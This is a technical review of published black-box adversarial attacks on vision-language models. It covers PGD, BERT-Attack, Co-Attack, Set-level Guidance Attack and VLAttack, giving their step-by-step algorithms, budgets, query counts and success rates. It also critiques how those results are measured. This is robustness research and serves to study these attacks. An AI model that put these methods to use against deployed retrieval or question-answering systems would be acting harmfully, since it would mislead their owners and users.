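# Black-box adversarial attacks on vision-language models: the published methods and what they leave untested

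## What a black-box attack on a vision-language model is

A vision-language pre-trained (VLP) model is a neural network that has learned how pictures relate to language from a very large set of image-text pairs. Developers use it as is, or fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task), to find the caption that fits a photograph, find the photograph that fits a caption, write captions, or locate the part of a picture that a phrase describes. An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image or a text so that the model under attack, called the victim model, gets the task wrong. The attack is black-box if the attacker works without the victim's parameters (its learned numbers) and gradients (the derivatives that show how each input value affects the output).

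Researchers test these attacks mostly on image-text retrieval, so the way a model ranks candidates matters for nearly everything that follows.

### Two kinds of model, two ways of ranking

CLIP is the simpler kind. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a direction in a space both encoders share. Training compares every image in a batch of N pairs with every text in the batch. It raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs (1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles) and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. A batch of 32,768 pairs gives over a billion false pairings. An image and a caption form a positive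 pair if the caption describes the image and a negative pair if it doesn't. Attack papers usually test two versions of CLIP, one with a vision transformer as its image encoder and one with an older convolutional network (CNN).

ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), keeps the two separate encoders and the contrastive training but adds a third network, a six-layer multimodal encoder. This encoder mixes image features into the text features and outputs the probability that the image and text belong together. Its training included hard negatives, which are captions that nearly fit the picture but get a detail wrong. TCL, another common test model, has the same architecture but different training objectives. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, called models like ALBEF and TCL fused and models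 like CLIP aligned, and these terms are still used.

In image-to-text retrieval (TR), the model searches a gallery of captions for those that match a query image. In text-to-image retrieval (IR), it searches a gallery of images for those that match a query caption. CLIP ranks every item in the gallery by its cosine similarity to the query. ALBEF and TCL first use the similarity between separate image and text embeddings to pick a shortlist, then rank the shortlist using scores from the multimodal encoder.

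An attack can succeed by keeping the correct caption off that shortlist, because the multimodal encoder, however good, never scores a caption that isn't on it. Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this. They attacked ALBEF with full access on Flickr30K, a standard collection of photographs with five captions each, and changed both image and text. The attack succeeded in 66.4% of image-to-text cases when it targeted the full output of the separate encoders, and in 65.7% when it targeted the full output of the multimodal encoder. For retrieval, then, an attacker loses little by ignoring the multimodal encoder, which is the part that distinguishes a fused model from an aligned one.

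### Adversarial examples and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one and that the model nonetheless gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its usual mathematical form. Fix a set S of permitted changes, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. For an input x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

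max L(x + δ, y), over all δ in S.

The perturbation budget defines S. For images, nearly all the work on VLP models allows each pixel value to move by at most 2/255. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can move at most two steps up or down, which a person would struggle to notice. For text, the budget is one word per caption.

The pixel budget keeps the picture looking the same to a human, but the word budget doesn't keep the caption's meaning the same, because it only counts words. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that any substitution is allowed as long as the number of replaced words stays within the limit. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model filling the gap in "I … you" may produce "love" or "hate" equally well. If an attack turns a caption into a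 description of something else, a model that stops matching it to the photograph has arguably made no mistake. Success rates that include text changes may therefore count some correct responses as successful attacks.

### Changing the pixels: projected gradient descent

Most image attacks in this field rest on projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues studied in image classifiers. It runs as follows.

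1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.
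5. Repeat from step 2.

As a formula, with Π for the projection:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ)) )

The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step as large as the whole budget. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses ten steps of 0.5/255, and later papers have copied its settings. Without the projection, ten such steps could move a pixel value 5/255 from its starting point, two and a half times the budget.

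Retrieval, unlike classification, has no label for an attack to change, so Zhang and colleagues attacked the embeddings. They pushed the changed image's embedding away from the original's, measuring the gap by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Lu and colleagues, and others after them, instead lower the cosine similarity between the image and its captions.

PGD needs gradients, and a black-box attacker doesn't have the victim model's. The attacker usually runs PGD on a surrogate model they have full access to, and hopes the resulting image also works on the victim. With plain PGD, it mostly doesn't. In tests by Lu and colleagues on Flickr30K, images computed on ALBEF succeeded in 52.45% of image-to-text cases against ALBEF but only 3.06% against TCL, even though the two models share an architecture. Much of the research on transfer attacks is an effort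 to close this gap.

### Changing a word: BERT-Attack

Words can't be changed in small steps along a gradient, because no word lies halfway between "dog" and "horse". Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, got around this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They attacked text classifiers, such as one that labels reviews as positive or negative, and assumed that the attacker can send texts to the classifier and read the scores it returns.

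1. Replace each word in turn with a blank and record how far the victim's score for the correct label falls. The words with the largest falls are the vulnerable ones.
2. Give BERT the sentence with the vulnerable word still in place, and take its likeliest candidates for that position. Blanking the word would discard too much: in "I like the cat", nothing but the word itself rules out "dog".
3. Try the candidates on the victim. If one flips the answer, stop. If none does, keep the most damaging and go on to the next vulnerable word.

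On Yelp reviews, this attack cut a fine-tuned BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1%. It changed about 4% of the words and used an average of 273 queries per review.

The version used in VLP papers has the same name but works differently. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the attacker masks each word in turn to find which one changes the caption's embedding most, again measured by KL divergence. BERT then suggests replacements, typically ten, and the attacker keeps the one that most weakens the match between the caption and the image. All of this runs on the surrogate, so the attack needs no queries to the victim model, whereas the original needed hundreds.

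Word changes also transfer far better than pixel changes. Captions that Lu and colleagues altered with the help of ALBEF succeeded in 11.57% of image-to-text cases on ALBEF, 12.64% on TCL and 29.33% on the transformer version of CLIP, so they worked better on the two models they were not tuned for. A plausible reason is that the loose word budget lets an attack replace a noun, which changes the caption's meaning whichever network processes it, whereas a faint pixel pattern exploits the quirks of one network.

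### What the attacker can get hold of

"Black-box" covers several quite different situations. The table sets them out.

| What the attacker has | How the attack proceeds | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's parameters and gradients | Run PGD directly on the victim | White-box |
| A surrogate, and nothing from the victim | Compute the example on the surrogate, then send it to the victim | Black-box (transfer attack) |
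| The public model from which the victim was fine-tuned | Compute the example on the public model, then apply it to the fine-tuned version | Black-box, though "gray-box" fits too |
| Scores the victim returns | Try changes on the victim and keep those that lower the right score | Black-box (query attack) |
| Only the victim's final answer (hard-label feedback) | Try changes on the victim, learning only whether the answer changed | Black-box (query attack) |

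So authors in this field have used "black-box" for every row except the first. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, a survey by Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), splits black-box attacks into query-based and surrogate-based ones, and keeps "gray-box" for an attacker with partial knowledge of the victim's architecture or parameters. An attacker who has the public model from which the victim was fine-tuned has that kind of partial knowledge. VLAttack is the best-known attack of this kind. Ren and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack on fine-tuned models, while Liu and colleagues list it among the query attacks.

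The rows vary in both how closely the attacker's own model resembles the victim and how much the victim returns when queried. An attacker can have plenty of one and none of the other, so the rows can't be ranked from more access to less. For example, a transfer attack from ALBEF to TCL uses no feedback but starts from a model very similar to the victim, while a hard-label attacker may have no related model but can send many queries. The distinction can blur even within a single paper. Liu and colleagues describe black-box attack as a setting in which "only the predicted results are accessible", but their method doesn't use the victim's predictions.

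### When an attack counts as a success

Liu and colleagues state the condition formally. Let v be an image and t its caption, v′ and t′ the altered versions, and D′ the gallery of altered captions. Write F(v′, D′)ₖ for the k captions that the victim ranks highest. An image-to-text attack succeeds when

t′ ∉ F(v′, D′)ₖ, with ‖v′ − v‖∞ ≤ εᵥ and d(t′, t) ≤ εₜ.

In words, the matching caption is missing from the top k, no pixel value has changed by more than εᵥ (here 2/255), and the caption has changed by at most εₜ (here one word). Text-to-image retrieval swaps the roles of image and caption.

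The prime on D′ means that the attacker has altered the captions in the gallery as well as the query, which requires much more access than uploading one photograph to another company's search engine.

A small example illustrates the condition. The query is a photograph of a woman mending a bicycle, and the gallery holds five captions. The similarity scores are invented to represent the output of an aligned victim model. For simplicity, the attacker changes only the matching caption.

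| Caption | Clean | Image altered | Image and one word altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman repairs a bicycle outside a shop (correct) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| A man rides a bicycle along a canal | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Two women drink coffee at a pavement table | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| A boy throws a stone into a lake | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A train waits at a platform | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

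On the clean photograph, the correct caption ranks first by a wide margin. The pixel change lowers its score by 0.06, but it still ranks first, so the image attack alone fails. The attacker then replaces "bicycle" with "vehicle" in the correct caption. Its score drops to 0.24, and the caption about the man by the canal moves into first place. The attack succeeds at rank 1 but fails at rank 2, because the correct caption is still among the top two.

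Real results follow the same pattern. In the ALBEF-to-TCL tests by Lu and colleagues, altering the image alone succeeded in 3.06% of image-to-text cases, altering the text alone in 12.64%, and altering both in 17.60%. Altering both succeeded more often in text-to-image cases, at 32.95%. This is probably partly because a Flickr30K photograph has five correct captions, all of which the attack has to keep out of first place, while a caption has only one correct photograph.

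The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attack succeeds. Papers mostly report it at rank 1, under the label R@1, but they don't all use the same denominator. Ren and colleagues count only the matches that the victim got right before the attack, and report the share of those that drop out of the top k. *VEAttack* (2025), which presents an attack on image encoders, divides by all the adversarial queries. Suppose a victim ranks a correct caption first for 90 of 100 clean images, and an attack spoils 45 of those 90 while the ten it already got wrong stay wrong. The first method gives 50% and the second 55%. An attack that changes nothing would score 0% by the first method and 10% by the second.

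A figure from Lu and colleagues helps show how the main comparison tables calculate ASR. They report an image-to-text ASR of 1.10% for PGD images computed on the CNN version of CLIP and sent to the transformer version. If that were a share of all queries, CLIP would have ranked a correct caption first for almost 99% of the attacked images, which would be hard to believe even for clean images. Their tables almost certainly count only matches that were correct before the attack. Liu and colleagues reprint the 1.10%, although their description of the metric seems to mean a count over all cases.

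The abstract of HQA-VLAttack (Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025; open copy from 2026) describes black-box attack research on VLP models as "in its infancy", with "only a handful of methods" available.

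## Set-level Guidance Attack: using several captions and image sizes

Many later transfer attacks build on Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) or use it as a baseline. Lu and colleagues presented it at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2023. They designed it to fix the weaknesses of Co-Attack, an earlier white-box method that worked well on the model it had full access to but poorly on others.

### Co-Attack: changing image and caption together

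The simplest way to attack both inputs is to run PGD on the image and BERT-Attack on the caption separately. Later papers call this Sep-Attack. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the two changes can undo each other. One of their examples uses visual entailment, where the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Changing only the picture moved ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the attack failed once they added an independently computed word change.

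Co-Attack (2022) coordinates the two. It changes the caption first, because it is hard to optimise over words, and then searches for an image change with the new caption already in place. Let f_I be the image encoder, f_T the text encoder and L the KL divergence between two embeddings. As before, v and t are the clean image and caption, and v′ and t′ the altered ones. Against an aligned model such as CLIP, the image step maximises

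L( f_I(v′), f_I(v) ) + α · L( f_I(v′), f_T(t′) )

The first term pushes the altered image away from the original image, and the second pushes it away from the altered caption. Against a fused model, Co-Attack can work on the output of the multimodal encoder, f_M, instead:

L( f_M(v′, t′), f_M(v, t′) ) + α · L( f_M(v′, t′), f_M(v, t) )

The first term measures what the image change adds once the caption has changed, and the second measures how far both changes together move the pair from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues set the weight α to 3, but found that values from 1 to 5 worked about equally well.

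When the attacker had full access to the victim model, Co-Attack, which coordinates the changes to image and text, usually succeeded more often than attacking the two inputs separately. In image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30K, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 73.8% on the transformer version of CLIP (CLIP-ViT) and from 65.7% to 70.6% on ALBEF. On MSCOCO, a larger collection of captioned photographs, it did slightly worse than separate attacks on ALBEF, at 58.84% against 60.54%.

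These rates aren't comparable with the later ones in this section. The CLIP-ViT figure rises to 79.5% at rank 5, although keeping every correct caption out of the top five is harder than keeping them all out of first place. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to have reported the fall in accuracy over all queries, which can be larger at rank 5 because accuracy starts higher there. Lu and colleagues measured success differently and report 93.25% for the same attack on the same model.

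### How badly it transfers

Lu and colleagues then computed adversarial examples on one model and tested them on others. The table gives their image-to-text success rates at rank 1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate. CLIP-CNN is CLIP with the convolutional image encoder.

| Attack | ALBEF (white-box) | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, image only | 52.45% | 3.06% | 8.96% | 10.34% |
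| BERT-Attack, caption only | 11.57% | 12.64% | 29.33% | 32.69% |
| Sep-Attack | 65.69% | 17.60% | 31.17% | 32.82% |
| Co-Attack | 77.16% | 15.21% | 23.60% | 25.12% |
| SGA | 97.24% | 45.42% | 33.38% | 34.93% |

Co-Attack beats Sep-Attack by more than 11 points on ALBEF, the source model, but does worse on all three victim models. On TCL, it scores 15.21%, against 17.60% for Sep-Attack. On CLIP-ViT, it also scores lower than the attack that only changes a word.

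A breakdown in the supplement to Lu and colleagues' paper shows that Co-Attack's weakness lies in its captions. On TCL, its captions alone succeed in 9.38% of cases, compared with 12.64% for BERT-Attack. Its images alone succeed in 4.64%, slightly more than the 3.06% for plain PGD, so the image step, where the coordination happens, did not weaken the attack.

Co-Attack's deficit also depends on the set-up. With TCL as the surrogate and ALBEF as the victim, Co-Attack scores higher than Sep-Attack (23.15% against 20.13%). On MSCOCO, the two attacks are nearly equal from ALBEF to TCL (32.62% and 32.83%). When Ren and colleagues re-ran both on Flickr30K in 2026, they got 18.65% for Co-Attack and 18.55% for Sep-Attack. It seems fairer to conclude that coordinating the two changes doesn't reliably improve transfer than to conclude that it makes transfer worse.

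### The diagnosis: the other captions

Lu and colleagues attribute Co-Attack's poor transfer to its use of a single image-caption pair. An image-to-text attack on a Flickr30K photograph succeeds only if none of the photograph's five correct captions ranks first, but Co-Attack pushes the image away from only one of them. On the surrogate, this usually moves the image away from the other four as well, since they describe the same scene and have similar embeddings. The victim's embeddings are arranged differently, so the image may still lie close to one of those four.

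A second annotator might describe the previous section's photograph of a woman mending a bicycle as "A cyclist kneels beside her upturned bike". An attack that lowers the photograph's similarity to "A woman repairs a bicycle outside a shop" could succeed on ALBEF against both captions. But if TCL relies more on the kneeling figure than on the shop, it may still rank the second caption first, in which case the attack fails on TCL.

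Lu and colleagues defined two events to measure how often this happens. Event A is that ALBEF matches the altered image to none of its captions, so the white-box attack has worked. Event B is that the victim model matches the same image to a correct caption other than the one used to compute the alteration. They report how often A occurs, and how often B occurs among the images where A did.

| Attack | Event A on ALBEF | Event B given A: TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
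|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 74.60% | 46.78% | 41.69% | 41.82% |
| Co-Attack | 80.60% | 50.50% | 40.82% | 42.93% |
| SGA | 97.20% | 28.91% | 34.67% | 38.58% |

Of every 1,000 images altered by Co-Attack, about 806 fool ALBEF completely, and about 407 of those then match one of the other captions on TCL. For SGA, the numbers are about 972 and 281. The improvement is much smaller on the two CLIP models, which suggests that SGA will help less there.

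The supplement adds evidence from ALBEF itself, using a gallery of 5,000 captions. Co-Attack pushed an image's worst-hit correct caption down to around 2,400th place but its least affected one only to around 600th, and Sep-Attack left a similar gap. Both captions rank low enough for the attack to succeed on ALBEF, but the least affected one has fewer places to climb to be retrieved on another model.

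Other figures in the same supplement make the diagnosis look incomplete. Lu and colleagues took the images that no longer matched their own attacked captions on ALBEF and counted how many also failed to match those captions on TCL. For Co-Attack, 40.51% did. TCL still matched the remaining 59.49% to the captions the attack had pushed them away from. If "match" means the same thing in both counts, this happened at least as often as a match with one of the other captions. Neglecting the other captions is one reason transfer fails, but the push away from the first caption often doesn't transfer either.

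### The three steps of SGA

SGA replaces the single image-caption pair with a set of M captions, t₁ to t_M, and a set of resized copies of the image. Instead of KL divergence, it uses the cosine similarity, written cos below, between the outputs of the separate image and text encoders. Like any transfer attack, it runs entirely on the surrogate.

**Step 1: change every caption.** For each caption, SGA looks for the one-word change that makes it least similar to the clean image:

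tᵢ′ = argmax −cos( f_T(tᵢ′), f_I(v) ), within the word budget

The search is the adapted BERT-Attack from the previous section, with ten candidate words.

**Step 2: change the image against all of those captions, at several sizes.** Let g(v′, s) be the altered image resized by a factor s, and let S be the set of factors, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50. SGA then solves

v′ = argmax −Σᵢ Σₛ cos( f_T(tᵢ′), f_I(g(v′, s)) ), within the pixel budget

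With five captions and five image sizes, the sum has 25 terms, so each PGD step combines 25 gradients. A pixel change that lowers the similarity to one caption but raises it for the other four has little influence on the step. The published algorithm also adds a little random noise to each resized copy.

**Step 3: change the caption again, against the new image.** The last step repeats step 1 with v′ in place of v:

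t′ = argmax −cos( f_T(t′), f_I(v′) ), within the word budget

Step 3 starts again from the clean caption, because changing a caption from step 1 a second time could exceed the one-word budget. The captions from step 1 therefore serve only as targets for the image, and the attacker submits v′ with the captions from step 3.

The attack resizes images because image models tend to give much the same output for a picture at different sizes, so each size works as a slightly different surrogate without requiring another model. Resizing probably also rules out some fragile perturbations. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation that alternates from one pixel to the next largely vanishes at half size, while a coarser one survives. Coarser perturbations seem less likely to depend on the details of one network.

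The budgets are the usual 2/255 and one word, with ten PGD steps.

### Results

With full access to ALBEF, SGA succeeds in 97.24% of image-to-text cases, which leaves little room for improvement. On TCL, it succeeds in 45.42%, three times Co-Attack's rate. For text-to-image retrieval on TCL, SGA raises the success rate from Co-Attack's 29.49% to 55.25%. Ren and colleagues got a similar image-to-text result on TCL, 45.84%, when they ran the test themselves.

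The gain on CLIP is far smaller. SGA's 33.38% on CLIP-ViT is only about two points above Sep-Attack, and about four above changing one word and leaving the image unchanged. In text-to-image retrieval on the same model, Sep-Attack does better, at 45.23% against 44.16%, although Lu and colleagues write that SGA outperforms earlier methods in all settings. SGA has a larger advantage on MSCOCO, where it succeeds in 57.06% of image-to-text cases from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, compared with 44.03% for Sep-Attack.

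Attacks transfer even less well from CLIP. Examples computed on CLIP-ViT succeed in 13.40% of image-to-text cases on ALBEF and 16.23% on TCL, a few percentage points more than Sep-Attack. Between the two CLIP models, the success rate is 38.76% from the transformer to the CNN and 31.24% in the other direction. SGA's large improvement is thus mostly limited to transfer between ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture.

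Lu and colleagues also tested SGA when it changes only one of the two inputs, which matters because some attackers can upload a picture but can't edit the victim's captions. Changing only the images succeeds in 21.18% of image-to-text cases from ALBEF to TCL, far above the 3.06% for plain PGD. On CLIP-ViT, however, the image-only rate is 10.92%, against 8.96% for PGD. Changing only the captions succeeds in 27.24% of cases there, so the changed word accounts for most of the 33.38% that SGA achieves by changing both.

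### What the captions and sizes each contribute

Lu and colleagues also ran tests that varied one factor at a time. They name CLIP-ViT as the victim model in the main text but TCL in the supplement, and the numbers fit TCL. All the numbers are image-to-text success rates at rank 1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

| What varies | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Captions per image | 1 | 40.04% |
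| | 2 | 45.52% |
| | 3 | 45.84% |
| | 4 | 46.05% |
| | 5 | 45.94% |
| Image sizes | Original only | 34.04% |
| | Three, from 0.75 to 1.25 | 44.57% |
| | Five, from 0.50 to 1.50 | 45.94% |
| | Seven, from 0.25 to 1.75 | 44.15% |

The second caption adds more than five points to the attack success rate, and the third, fourth and fifth add almost nothing. The standard result for SGA on TCL varies by about 0.6 points, so the differences between two captions and five could easily be noise. Removing resizing lowers the rate by almost 12 points, about twice the effect of the extra captions, but using more than five sizes doesn't help.

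This doesn't fit the diagnosis well. If the neglected captions were the main obstacle, SGA restricted to one caption should do about as badly as Co-Attack, which scores 15.21%. The restricted version scores 40.04%, so using several captions, which the paper presents as its central idea, accounts for about six of the 30 points gained. Resizing doesn't explain all of the rest, since SGA still reaches 34.04% at the original image size.

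Something else in the design must contribute a lot to SGA's performance, and the ablations don't isolate it. One candidate is the quantity that SGA optimises. Lu and colleagues ran Co-Attack on ALBEF through the multimodal encoder, whereas SGA lowers the similarity between the separate image and text embeddings, which ALBEF and TCL use to pick their shortlists.

The order of the steps made little difference. Changing the image first, then the caption, then the image again gave 45.84%, almost the same as the standard order. Adding another round of image and caption changes raised the rate to 48.37% but doubled the computation. It is less clear whether the third step is worth including, because transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT improved from 32.39% to 35.71% when Ren and colleagues removed it.

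### Borrowing tricks from image classification

Researchers had worked on transfer between image classifiers for years before anyone studied it in VLP models, so Lu and colleagues first checked whether the existing techniques would do. They tried three:

- MI adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, so that the search is less likely to follow a quirk of the surrogate.
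- DIM randomly resizes and pads the image during the search.
- PNA_PO is a technique designed for vision transformers, the kind of image encoder that ALBEF uses.

Adding MI, DIM or PNA_PO to Sep-Attack brought no useful improvement. On TCL, the image-to-text success rate went from 17.60% to 16.02% with MI, 16.75% with DIM and 18.44% with PNA_PO. On CLIP-ViT, all three lowered it from 31.17% to between 22% and 25%. They also weakened the attack on ALBEF itself, where PNA_PO reduced the rate from 65.69% to 40.56%.

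The drop on CLIP-ViT is suspicious, however. These techniques only affect how the attacker computes the image, and changing a word while leaving the image alone already scores 29.33% on that model. A weaker image perturbation shouldn't take the combined attack so far below that. The runs with the added techniques may have differed from the baseline in another way, such as which embedding the text attack targeted. When Lu and colleagues altered captions using ALBEF's full text embedding instead of its summary vector, the attack scored 23.31% on CLIP-ViT, close to the rates in question.

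MI and DIM helped Co-Attack more than the paper's phrase "minimal improvement" implies. MI raised Co-Attack's rate on TCL from 15.21% to 25.40%, and DIM raised it to 22.23%. The gains on the CLIP models were only one or two points, and the white-box rate on ALBEF again fell sharply, from 77.16% to 64.86% with MI and to 47.03% with DIM. Both versions remained well below SGA's 45.42% on TCL.

SGA's most valuable component, resizing, also draws on image classification. Lu and colleagues justify it by citing an attack on image classifiers, although that attack darkens the image by scaling its pixel values and doesn't change its size. Zhang and colleagues had already tried this pixel scaling in their white-box tests on Flickr30K, where it raised the success rate of an image-only attack on ALBEF from 66.1% to 70.2%, while momentum lowered it to 61.2%. That result doesn't rule out momentum, since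 Ren and colleagues use a momentum-based optimiser in their own transfer attack. The experiments by Lu and colleagues show that three particular techniques fell well short of SGA when added to attacks that ignore most of the captions, but they don't show that methods from image classification are unsuited to VLP models.

Later work has continued to borrow from SGA. In *SA-Attack*, He, Jia and colleagues (2023) kept SGA's three steps but argued that resizing alone gives too little variety. They also cut the image into blocks, transformed each one differently, and randomly edited the captions, for example by swapping words or replacing them with synonyms.

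### Where the captions come from

Standard SGA needs about five accurate captions for each image. Flickr30K and MSCOCO include them because several annotators described each photograph. An attacker starting from an ordinary picture would have to write the captions or generate them with a captioning model. This is a modest obstacle, since two captions worked as well as five.

The benchmark also gives the attacker a less obvious advantage. The five captions that SGA pushes the image away from are the five correct answers in the victim's gallery, so the attacker knows exactly which sentences to keep the victim from returning. An outsider would have to guess the wording of the gallery's captions. The one-caption test comes closest to that situation because its image step uses only one of the five correct answers. The 40.04% result in that test is encouraging for the attacker, but it still depends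 on having an exact caption from the gallery and on changing the text as well as the image.

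## VLAttack: from a public model to its private fine-tuned versions

SGA transfers best when the surrogate and the victim share an architecture. VLAttack, a method from NeurIPS 2023, relies on a closer relationship between the two, because its surrogate is the public model that the victim's owner fine-tuned. Suppose a shop downloads BLIP, a public VLP model, fine-tunes it on its own product photographs and puts it online to answer customers' questions. An attacker outside the shop can't see the new parameters but can download the original BLIP and use it as the surrogate.

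### What the attacker has and sees

*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) calls the public model F and the fine-tuned model S. The attacker has full access to F. Fine-tuning changes every parameter, so the attacker doesn't know S's parameters, but S keeps all or most of F's structure. With encoder-only models such as ViLT and BLIP, the owner may replace the last prediction layer to suit the new task. Encoder-decoder models such as OFA and UniTAB output every answer, even bounding-box coordinates, as a sequence of tokens, so F and S have identical structures.

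The attacker can also send S an image and a text and see whether the answer has changed. This is hard-label feedback, since the algorithm never uses a score from the victim.

Yin and colleagues simulated private models by taking publicly available fine-tuned models and not letting the attack use their parameters. Using public models makes the tests easier to repeat. The models had been fine-tuned on standard benchmark datasets, not on a company's own records.

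For most tasks, VLAttack can change each pixel value by up to 16/255, eight times SGA's limit. It can change only one word of the text, as in the retrieval papers, but it adds a similarity check. The attacker embeds the original and reworded sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder and drops any rewording whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.95.

### The image attack

VLAttack starts with the image, using a method that Yin and colleagues call the block-wise similarity attack (BSA). A transformer processes its input in a series of blocks, each of which produces a list of feature vectors. BSA compares these vectors for the clean image v and the altered image v′ in every block of the public model:

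L = Σ cos( aᵢⱼ(v), aᵢⱼ(v′) ) + Σ cos( bₖⱼ(v, t), bₖⱼ(v′, t) )

Here aᵢⱼ is the j-th feature vector in block i of the image encoder, and bₖⱼ is the j-th image feature in block k of the transformer that processes the image and text t together. The attacker uses PGD to minimize L, so that the altered image's features differ from the original's at every depth of the network.

The loss doesn't use a correct answer, which matters because F and S often do different tasks. For example, F may have learned to fill in missing words, while S answers questions or draws boxes. Attacking F's predictions would therefore have little relevance to S's, so VLAttack targets the features, which only requires some of F's internal processing to survive fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues argue that the encoder's final output changes a lot in fine-tuning, so they also disturb the intermediate blocks.

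In VLAttack's ablations, attacking the image encoder and the joint transformer together worked better on most tasks than attacking either alone. Attacking only the image encoder had very little effect on ViLT in a visual reasoning task. ViLT's image encoder is a single linear layer, so nearly all of the processing happens in the joint transformer.

### The text attack and the cross-search

After 20 PGD steps, the attacker sends the altered image to the victim with the original text. If the answer changes, the attack ends. If not, the attacker restores the clean image and tries BERT-Attack on the text, sending each rewording that passes the similarity test to the victim. In one of the paper's examples, replacing "kid" with "child" has no effect, but replacing "small" with "cute" changes the answer. "Cute" isn't a synonym of "small", so the 0.95 threshold evidently allows some changes of meaning.

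If every rewording fails, the attacker combines the two inputs in what Yin and colleagues call the iterative cross-search attack:

1. Rank the failed rewordings by similarity to the original text and keep the top K. K is the number of rewordings or 20, whichever is smaller.
2. Send the victim the altered image together with the first rewording.
3. If the answer hasn't changed, run BSA again on the public model with that rewording as the text. The 20 remaining PGD steps are shared equally among the K rewordings.
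4. Send the newly altered image with the same rewording.
5. If that fails too, keep the new image, take the next rewording and return to step 2.

With three rewordings, each gets six PGD steps. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what material a table is made of, and the first two rewordings only change "made" to "make" and "material" to "materials". The search starts with the most similar rewordings, so it tends to find small edits like these before riskier ones.

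### How many queries it takes

The algorithm allows an upper limit to be worked out. The image attack needs one query. The text attack needs one for each rewording that passes the similarity test; call their number R. The cross-search needs two for each of its K rewordings. Yin and colleagues set the total number of PGD steps, N, to 40 and the number before the first query, Nₛ, to 20, so K can't exceed N − Nₛ = 20. The limit is therefore

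1 + R + 2 · min(R, 20)

| Rewordings that pass the test (R) | Most queries to the victim |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 20 | 61 |
| 62 | 103 |

The settings cap the cross-search at 40 queries but don't cap the text attack, so the total number of queries has no fixed maximum. The last row is a rough upper limit for an ordinary question. Questions in VQAv2, a standard visual question answering dataset, average 6.21 words, so the usual ten candidates per word would give about 62 rewordings even if the similarity test rejected none.

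The formula doesn't count the query the attacker may need to learn the victim's answer to the clean input. It also leaves out the original BERT-Attack's word ranking, which would add about six more queries for a VQAv2 question and require the victim's scores. Hard-label feedback doesn't include those scores, and the published algorithm doesn't show where the ranking takes place.

Yin and colleagues report no measured query counts in the paper or its appendices, but their success rates give a rough idea of how many queries an attack usually took. BSA alone, with all 40 steps, fooled the fine-tuned ViLT in 65.20% of VQAv2 cases. It runs only 20 steps before VLAttack's first query, so its success rate at that point is probably somewhat lower, but about half or more of the attacks on ViLT likely ended after one query. On BLIP, where BSA alone succeeded in 25.04% of cases, most attacks must have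 taken more than one query.

### Results

For each dataset, Yin and colleagues took 5,000 examples that the victim had answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong after the attack. The tasks in the table are visual question answering (VQAv2), judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs (NLVR2), visual entailment (SNLI-VE) and drawing a box around the object a phrase describes (RefCOCO). The third column gives the best of three older attacks that distort the internal features of image models.

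| Victim | Task | Best older image attack | BERT-Attack | Co-Attack | BSA alone | VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | VQAv2 | 50.36% | 17.24% | 35.13% | 65.20% | 78.05% |
| ViLT | NLVR2 | 35.13% | 32.18% | 42.04% | 52.17% | 66.65% |
| BLIP | VQAv2 | 11.84% | 21.04% | 14.24% | 25.04% | 48.78% |
| BLIP | NLVR2 | 10.22% | 33.08% | 8.70% | 27.16% | 52.66% |
| UniTAB | VQAv2 | 41.80% | 14.20% | 33.87% | 48.40% | 62.20% |
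| UniTAB | RefCOCO | 75.24% | 13.68% | 56.48% | 89.70% | 93.52% |
| OFA | VQAv2 | 40.02% | 10.22% | 51.16% | 54.05% | 78.82% |
| OFA | SNLI-VE | 20.90% | 10.51% | 18.66% | 29.19% | 41.78% |
| OFA | RefCOCO | 27.06% | 13.15% | 32.04% | 40.82% | 56.62% |

Attacks on RefCOCO use a smaller pixel budget, 4/255, and succeed when the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one falls to half or less. UniTAB fails far more often than OFA on this task, although the two models have similar structures and differ mainly in their training.

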